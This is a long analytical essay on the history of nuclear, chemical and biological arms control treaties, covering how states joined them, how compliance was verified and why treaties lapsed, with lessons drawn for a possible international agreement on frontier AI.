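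| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith (Article VI) |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a majority decides on an extension |

Mexico pressed for the changes on peaceful use and disarmament, Sweden for regular reviews and Italy for a limited duration. But these countries did not get everything they wanted. Article VI, on disarmament, contains no timetable and names no specific steps. States without nuclear weapons also wanted a binding promise that nobody would use such weapons against them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead sponsored a Security Council resolution on helping the victims of a nuclear attack. India, which sat on the committee, asked for much more and never joined the treaty.

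The amendments to the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted support. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the amended text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed the treaty on the first day it was open for signature.

### Who joined, and how far patrons mattered

Most states eventually joined nuclear non-proliferation treaties, although some took decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) states that these treaties now commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of those ten are the nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and the other five belong to no such treaty.

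Verdier groups the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by how much they had to give up to comply. Mexico, Ecuador, Senegal and Morocco had little use for a bomb and ratified quickly. Sweden could have built one, but its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden's decision would depend on whether West Germany built one. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a weapon, and dropped the plan only after the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor and promised to keep its forces in the country.

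To test the pattern, Verdier used data on 157 countries and estimated how quickly those outside the treaty ratified it. A country with a long-standing military rival joined at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent, roughly cancelling out the effect of a rival (0.59 × 1.71 ≈ 1). The number of states already in the treaty made no noticeable difference, which counts against the hope that early members will draw in the rest by example.

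These are correlations, and superpowers may have given guarantees to countries that were already likely to cooperate. The pattern also does not hold in Latin America, where members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, joined more slowly than other countries.

Getting states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also required the suppliers of nuclear technology to act together. From 1977 to 1991, when suppliers were divided over exports, countries joined at about half the rate of other periods. France and China did not join until 1992, about 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

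North Korea shows that a patron's influence may not last. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed without delivering them. Verdier links North Korea's faster nuclear work to weakening Soviet protection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

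The 25-year limit that Italy had wanted on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the other members some leverage in 1995. Selezneva (2025) writes that about 170 states were expected to attend the conference on extending the treaty, that any option needed the support of at least 86, and that most members were undecided in the early 1990s. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, members obtained stronger reviews, a commitment to finish a comprehensive test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

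*A subtle call to greatness* attributes the extension to American dominance after the Cold War. While two superpowers competed for influence, a reluctant state could escape pressure from either of them. This became much harder after 1991. The explanation fits the timing, but the promises made in 1995 suggest that the United States still had to offer something.

The extension also removed the members' best source of leverage. The dispute over a Middle East zone resurfaced and blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2026 conference to both this resistance and the Iran war. Other states had added a duty to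 disarm to the superpowers' text, but they have never had a way to enforce it.

### Whether the treaty was collusion

Scholars disagree about whether the NPT is a grand bargain that most states accepted freely or a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept out competitors. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that neither account is complete without the other. The superpowers had to coerce some states, but this was practical only because most of the rest complied willingly.

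Suppose 90 of 100 states would rather nobody acquired the bomb than everybody did, while the other ten want it regardless. The 90 will forgo the bomb only if they expect someone to stop the ten. Two superpowers can pressure ten states but not a hundred. They also need to act together, because if only one applies pressure, the other can gain an ally by protecting the target.

Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers cooperated in negotiating and enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they test their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states did not join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* likewise describes a strong common interest in stopping the diffusion of power. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron says he thinks Cold War arms control in general helped the superpowers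 contain challenges to their dominance.

Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated, and the answer matters for AI. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers came to fear further proliferation because their newly nuclear allies, France and China, had become difficult to manage. The historian Leopoldo Nuti rejects this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017). He gives more weight to Soviet fears about Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want to stabilise their rivalry.

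If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China may not yet have enough reason to police other countries' AI, because no ally has used a frontier system to defy either of them. On Nuti's more encouraging account, mutual vulnerability could be reason enough, but so far neither government has offered to restrain its own partners. In the same forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

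### Biological weapons, then chemical weapons

Governments in Geneva had been discussing biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and it submitted a draft convention the next year. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected that a separate treaty would remove the pressure to ban chemical weapons.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers saw little military use for them because the United States had nuclear weapons, and his government did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap way of killing large numbers of people. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. On 5 August the two countries submitted matching drafts, as they had done for the NPT.

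The joint American and Soviet draft of the Biological Weapons Convention was weaker than the British one. It left out Britain's proposals to ban the use of biological weapons as well as their possession, and to have the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of use. Non-aligned states mainly gained a firmer promise to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. The General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. The two-power draft was easier to join partly because it required so little of members, and wide membership did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly violating the convention.

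France and China again stayed out, this time of the Biological Weapons Convention, which they joined in 1984. France had objected to its lack of international checks. Including them might have brought France in sooner, although the Soviet Union would probably have rejected them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer, and bilateral and multilateral talks went on side by side. By the late 1980s a conference of about forty states in Geneva had drafted much of a treaty. In September 1989 the US and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on their chemical stockpiles and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each. That agreement never took effect, but the two countries with by far the largest declared stockpiles had shown that they would destroy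 most of them under inspection, and the Geneva negotiators could use what the two sides had worked out.

The United States had wanted to keep a small stockpile of chemical weapons until every state capable of making them had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many developing countries objected to another treaty with separate rules for states that already had the weapons. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand to keep a stockpile and also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force. In January 1993, 130 states signed the convention in three days.

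Unlike the NPT and the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect without ratification by any particular country. It needed 65 ratifications, and the last of these set its entry into force for 29 April 1997. If the United States had not joined by then, it would have had no seat on the new organisation's first executive council and would later have faced restrictions on trade in some chemicals. The Senate approved the treaty five days before the deadline. In this case, other countries' decision to go ahead helped to bring in a great power.

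A patron also helped bring Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. After a deadly sarin attack near Damascus, the United States was threatening air strikes when Russia, Syria's protector, agreed with Washington on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Although this pressure got Syria to join, Syria later failed to cooperate fully with inspectors and, as Wasil and colleagues note, lost some of its rights under the convention. Egypt still refuses to join, citing Israel's nuclear weapons, which fits Verdier's finding that local rivalries keep states out.

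### What an AI agreement could use

The dates on which France and China joined suggest a lesson about drafting.

| Treaty | Great-power text | In force | France and China joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | July 1963 | October 1963 | Never |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1967 | March 1970 | 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1971 | March 1975 | 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | June 1990, on stockpiles only | April 1997 | Before it took effect |

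Of the four treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one that France and China helped draft, and the only one both had joined by the time it took effect. France had left its seat empty at the Geneva talks of the 1960s, and Beijing did not enter the UN until late 1971. The end of the Cold War also made the chemical treaty easier to join, so helping to draft it is only part of the explanation. Still, the countries that could most easily ignore an agreement between great powers were also the slowest to accept one they had not helped write.

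Bringing other states into an AI agreement first requires a draft they can join, and the United States and China do not yet have one. The closest they have come is their 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the first draft at the 2026 NPT review conference mentioned the same principle, but later drafts left it out. Russia had opposed such language before. One deleted passage in a document that failed anyway is weak evidence, but it suggests that agreement between the United States and China does little by itself to win other states' support for a principle.

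Most countries could accept limits on frontier AI while giving up little, as they did with the test ban in 1963. The United States and China also have benefits to offer countries that join. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, so they could supply it on condition that buyers accepted safeguards. Advanced chips could play a similar role. But China currently offers AI technology without requiring restraint in return. If the two powers compete for partners in this way, a country could get the technology without joining an agreement. To prevent this, they would need to agree on terms for sharing AI as well as limits on it.

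Great powers can press their allies to join an agreement, but the United States is better placed to do this than China. Many of the other countries that matter most to AI, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies, while China has few formal allies. Bell et al. (2023) argue, however, that American influence over countries considering nuclear weapons is declining and that Washington will have to "pay more" for their restraint. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that competition among the great powers is eroding the cooperation that supported the nuclear regime.

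Other states would also need a place to propose amendments. In the 1960s they could do this in the Geneva committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly and which had eight non-aligned members. Its successor, the Conference on Disarmament, has 65 members, works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the comprehensive test ban of 1996. An AI agreement would probably need a new, smaller body.

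That body should include the governments whose developers are closest behind the two leaders, even if including them makes the first text harder to finish. France and China took 24 years to join the NPT. Judging by how quickly open-weight models have caught up, an AI agreement could not go even one year without covering the next capable developer.

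## What nuclear agreements could verify, and how long they lasted

To check compliance with arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles, while the IAEA has tracked nuclear material in almost every country without nuclear weapons. The US-Soviet checks revealed more about actual weapons, but they ended with the treaties that created them, while the IAEA's checks continue.

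### What satellites could count

Talks on freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964. Eight years later the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a similar freeze. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to satellites, which had improved enough for each country to count the other's launchers without its help.

SALT I led to two agreements in 1972: an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. Neither provided for inspections, but missile silos are easy to check by satellite because they are large and cannot move. The ABM Treaty banned interfering with satellites, and later treaties went further. Baker describes a ban on covering mobile missiles with nets and a requirement to open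 certain roofs so that the other side could see underneath.

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, and satellites could not show how many each missile carried. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to a single missile, so the number of weapons each could launch kept rising during the freeze.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

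The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were fairly small and trucks could move them at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the Americans to use the visits to study its other weapons. As Coe and Vaynman recount, American officials then realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into factories working on stealth technology and radar. They concluded they could not accept their own proposal, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

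When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans proposed a narrower plan to monitor a single production site. A sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. According to memoirs and Politburo records, they decided that their generals had resisted inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

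The Americans set up their post at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets theirs in Utah. In Baker's account, thirty monitors lived beside a plant and never went inside it. A fence and cameras ensured that anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through designated gates, with advance notice. At the gate the monitors measured the cargo and, if they were still unsure, X-rayed it.

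By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The right to inspect ended ten years later, as the treaty provided, although its ban on these missiles had no end date.

### A year under New START

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, provided for inspections of long-range missiles and bombers. Later treaties changed both the limits and the verification rules.

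| | START (1991) | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | No limit | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in all |
| Warheads | 6,000, using an agreed number for each type of missile | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed | 1,550 deployed, using the actual number on each missile |
| Checks | Inspections, data exchange and factory monitoring | None | Inspections and data exchange |

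Under START, each side counted missiles and multiplied by the number of warheads agreed for that type, so nobody had to count the warheads on every missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that New START replaced these assumed numbers with actual counts, which were more accurate but needed closer inspection. It also dropped permanent monitoring at factories. Russia was by then adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, so the United States worried less about a hidden stockpile.

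Under New START, each country declared every six months how many warheads it had deployed in total, on land-based and submarine-based missiles, and at each missile or submarine base. Between declarations it had to report changes. For example, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk and sent another message when the missile arrived, so the United States knew when and where to look with its satellites. Each missile had a serial number that inspectors could compare with a shared database.

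Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year at short notice. Eight were at places that held only non-deployed weapons. The other ten were at operational bases, where the hosts first listed the number of warheads on every missile present. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

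Inspecting ten missiles a year can deter a large military build-up, but it is much less likely to catch a minor breach. For example, if one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads and inspectors chose ten missiles at random each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88 per cent chance within two years. If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, the chance in the first year would be 18 per cent.

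Some of the counting rules were arbitrary. A bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 or more, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found nothing to count. The treaty also did not count warheads in storage. When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350, but Russia objected to the way the Americans had converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers. The treaty let each country choose its own conversion method, and the other could ask for a demonstration but could not reject the method.

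The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

Russia stopped sending data in 2023, and what American officials could still determine afterward gives a rough measure of what the data and inspections had been worth. The officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), they were still highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, and they could not certify that it had complied. They added that some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections.

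Losing the inspections therefore left the Americans with less precise information, but they could still have detected a large violation. Their confidence in detecting one probably came partly from many years of earlier inspections and shared data, so it would have faded with time.

### Safeguards and what they missed

The IAEA checks nuclear material rather than missiles. According to Baker, making uranium or plutonium suitable for a weapon is the hardest step in building a bomb. Both materials are also rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material and its location. Inspectors then weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples, and compare buildings with the floor plans the state submitted. They leave cameras and tamper-evident seals so they do not have to recount everything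 on each visit.

This system worked well for declared sites, but until the 1990s it did little to find secret ones. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material declared there, while Iraq was trying to build a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The outside world learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

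The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to many more places, including undeclared sites if the agency has questions about them. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material that the state has not explained.

Inspectors still need to know where to look. Governments with spies and satellites often tell them, but no treaty requires this, and the IAEA has to consider whether a document from one government about its enemy is genuine. Sometimes a state's own explanation provides evidence against it. When the IAEA was investigating a suspected secret reactor in Syria, Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose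 as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was destroyed.

Baker finds no known major failures of the Additional Protocol system or of inspections under INF, START and New START. This is encouraging, but there were few known attempts to cheat, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

The number of parties affected how each system changed. Washington and Moscow could redesign their checks in a single negotiation, and in New START they relaxed some of them. The IAEA had to persuade states one at a time to accept the Additional Protocol, and some of the states that caused the most concern held out. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2016 but stopped in 2021 without ratifying it. But the IAEA could repair its system after the failure in Iraq without replacing the treaty.

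### How much a state can afford to reveal

Coe and Vaynman explain why agreements like these are so rare, even though an arms race can leave both rivals poorer and no safer. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, but inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country they are visiting. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

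A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons project costs 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that success would leave the cheat 60 better off than getting caught. A year of cheating then brings an expected gain of 5 (0.1 × 60 − 1). Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 10, which the cheat loses if the project succeeds or if inspectors find it first. If *d* is the chance that inspectors detect an unfinished project that year, honesty is the better choice when (0.1 + 0.9*d*) × 10 is at least 5, which means *d* must be at least about 44 per cent.

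If the project has a 15 per cent chance of success instead, the required chance of detection rises to about 76 per cent. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The two countries could agree to ban the slower weapon, but no level of inspection would let them ban the faster one.

In the model, some deal would always be possible without this conflict, however tempting it was to cheat. This implies that negotiators should spend less time trying to build trust and more time designing inspections that reveal very little besides compliance. The INF gate sensor and the covers on New START warheads both limited what inspectors could learn in this way.

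Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspections because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run low, and the head of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

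As a neutral body, the United Nations could in principle inspect everything in Iraq in the 1990s and report only whether the state had complied. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so investigating the programmes meant learning how to reach him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of sites that could reveal this, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that it had something to hide.

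Iran has since had reason to worry about inspections of its own sites. The 2015 deal gave the IAEA close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not, according to Coe and Vaynman, to military bases where inspectors might learn information useful for targeting. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's declared nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Other governments may now be slower to believe that openness is safe, whether or not inspections helped anyone choose the targets.

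The theory is more persuasive about how negotiators designed inspections than about when they reached agreement. Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspections largely by what leaders believed. Soviet beliefs changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, but so did much else in Soviet policy, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the new inspection plan from that of the new leader. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises her 2026 book as showing that the uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or by unrest can make arms control possible.

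### Why the two-party treaties ended

The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave, because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, not because Russia had violated the treaty. Technology and threats from outside the treaty had changed what the United States wanted. Moscow had once said that it might leave START if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, but the Arms Control Association notes that it stayed and went on to negotiate the Moscow Treaty.

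The INF Treaty ended largely over a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. Both sides' inspection rights had ended more than a decade earlier. NATO eventually backed the American accusation, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been bound by the treaty, had built a large force of the missiles it banned.

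The dispute over New START began with events outside the treaty. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended the treaty the following February. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin set two conditions for resuming: the United States had to stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and asked for an emergency meeting of the treaty's joint commission. Russia refused, and there was no third party to settle the dispute.

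The United States then retaliated by withholding its own data and notifications. Supporters of two-party agreements count on this reciprocity, but here it left both countries knowing less. Retaliation works differently under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors, the agency continued inspections in Japan and South Korea.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired. The United States did not accept the offer. The Quincy Institute reports that President Trump told an interviewer in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and his officials proposed talks that would include China.

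Some Americans blamed Russia's conduct. Mast (2026), who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the secretary of state that Russia had repeatedly violated the treaty while the United States remained constrained. Others wanted to accept the offer of another year of limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that Russia could add weapons faster than the United States could, and that the extra year would not stop the United States from preparing to deploy more warheads. China's absence from the treaty better explains why Washington wanted a different one than why it let this one lapse, because China needed time to build up its arsenal.

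The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about three decades with only two parties, but either party could end them alone. The United States left the larger Open Skies Treaty in 2020, as the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) notes, and Russia followed a year later. More than thirty other countries still belong to it, but it is much less useful because the surveillance flights it permits no longer cover the two most important countries.

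Countries outside the treaties also caused trouble. Washington wanted to constrain China, and Moscow wanted to constrain Britain and France. Leaving these countries out made the original agreements easier to reach but gave each side a reason to be dissatisfied later.

### Three leaders in Shenzhen

The American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way meeting on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. It also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

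The declaration set no deadline or format for this dialogue and committed no one to a new treaty, as Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* points out. It also did not mention talks on reducing the three arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term and China has always refused. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Putin as acknowledging that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in touch.

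All five recognised nuclear powers had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, in a statement that Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* printed in full. That statement went further in some ways, reaffirming the duty to negotiate on disarmament and saying that none of the five was aiming its nuclear weapons at another state. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and within about a year it had suspended New START.

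Still, the Shenzhen meeting brought together China and the two largest nuclear powers, whose earlier arms treaties with each other did not include China. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that President Xi called for regular high-level contacts and ways to manage crises. China seems more willing to discuss accidents and the spread of weapons than the size of its own arsenal. An exchange of missile data or a date for a first meeting of experts would be better evidence of progress than another joint statement.

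### Smaller arsenals, or fewer countries with them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has outlived every two-party treaty described here, but survival alone is a poor measure of success. The two-party treaties reduced nuclear arsenals, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not done. When the START era began, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. New START's limit was more than 80 per cent lower, and the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles.

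Treaties were not the only cause of these cuts. Critics told the US Senate that Russia would probably reduce its forces anyway, and the figures from 2018 partly support them. Russia had only 527 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700. But its warhead total was much closer to the limit, so the treaty may have kept it from putting more warheads on its existing missiles. Even if both countries would have made the cuts without a treaty, inspections let each confirm that the other was making them.

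The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main achievement has been to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. It does not let the IAEA count the warheads of the five recognised nuclear powers. Inspectors still account for the plutonium in Japan's civilian nuclear plants, but since February 2026 no inspector has had the right to count the warheads on American or Russian missiles.

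## Why the biological weapons ban has no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many parties as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no inspectors. Governments have tried to change this in a group of three states and in a forum open to every party. The three states carried out some visits before their effort stalled, and the open forum produced a nearly finished treaty text that never took effect.

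### A ban on purposes

Article I of the convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also forbids weapons designed to spread them. The ban depends on purpose instead of a list of agents, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but an army may not grow them to fill bombs. This wording covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972, but it means an inspector would have to judge what people intend to do with the material.

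Measuring quantities, as the IAEA does with plutonium, would help much less with biological agents, because a laboratory could destroy its stock before a visit and soon grow it again. With enough food and space, a single bacterium dividing every half hour would become 2⁴⁸ bacteria, or about 280 trillion, in a day. Equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons program, because it is dual-use. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that some experts on the convention increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

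A state that suspects a violation can consult the suspected state under Article V, privately or at a meeting of all the parties. If it complains to the Security Council under Article VI, the parties must cooperate with any investigation, but a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN Secretary-General can send experts without the Council's approval, but only to investigate the alleged use of a weapon, not its secret development.

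States have rarely used these procedures. In 1997 Cuba called a meeting of the parties to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. In 2022 Russia called one about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, with the same result. Russia then made the first complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without the vetoes. The convention has no standing inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and cleared the accused states.

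### Sverdlovsk and the secret programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed over 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet violation.

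On 2 April 1979, a military biological plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet Union again blamed the meat. The United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

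American experts disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged President Nixon to give up biological weapons, long considered the Soviet account plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could investigate in the city himself.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The victims had severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which is typical of inhaled anthrax, whereas anthrax from infected meat mainly attacks the gut. Meselson's team also interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the plant. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed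 that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

Meselson and his colleagues published these findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. They estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores. The case shows that investigators can establish the source of an outbreak if they can visit the area and talk to people there. But the convention gave nobody the right to do that in 1979, and a release that small would probably have escaped notice if the wind had blown away from the city.

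People who had worked in the wider programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. American and British leaders privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them. In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the convention, and in April he ordered an end to it. In May he acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

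### Three governments and the military sites

The United States and Britain had chosen private pressure partly to avoid damaging Gorbachev or the nuclear talks with him. In January 1991 that pressure got their experts into four Biopreparat sites that no treaty procedure had reached. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a researcher told a British visitor that the staff were working with smallpox, which senior officials there denied. Only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to keep the virus. A Soviet team visited American sites that December.

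In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on formal rules for these visits. Each country could visit any of the others' non-military biological sites at any time to resolve doubts, and visitors could interview staff and take samples. The three governments would then negotiate reciprocal visits to military sites.

American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then inspected plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in Britain and the United States. The United States had ended its own weapons programme in 1969, but because the visits were reciprocal, it unexpectedly had to let Russian officials into a private company whose commercial secrets had nothing to do with the dispute. American drug companies later firmly opposed routine inspections.

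The three governments never agreed on visits to military sites. The other two governments had the strongest doubts about Russia's main military biological institutes, including the one in Yekaterinburg, but Russia kept them closed, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

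Bilateral cooperation worked better in Kazakhstan, which had inherited a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk that could produce anthrax by the ton. Unlike Russia's army, the Kazakh government had no wish to keep the plant's secrets, so it let American experts in and accepted American money to dismantle the plant.

### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. These reports are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study what verification would involve.

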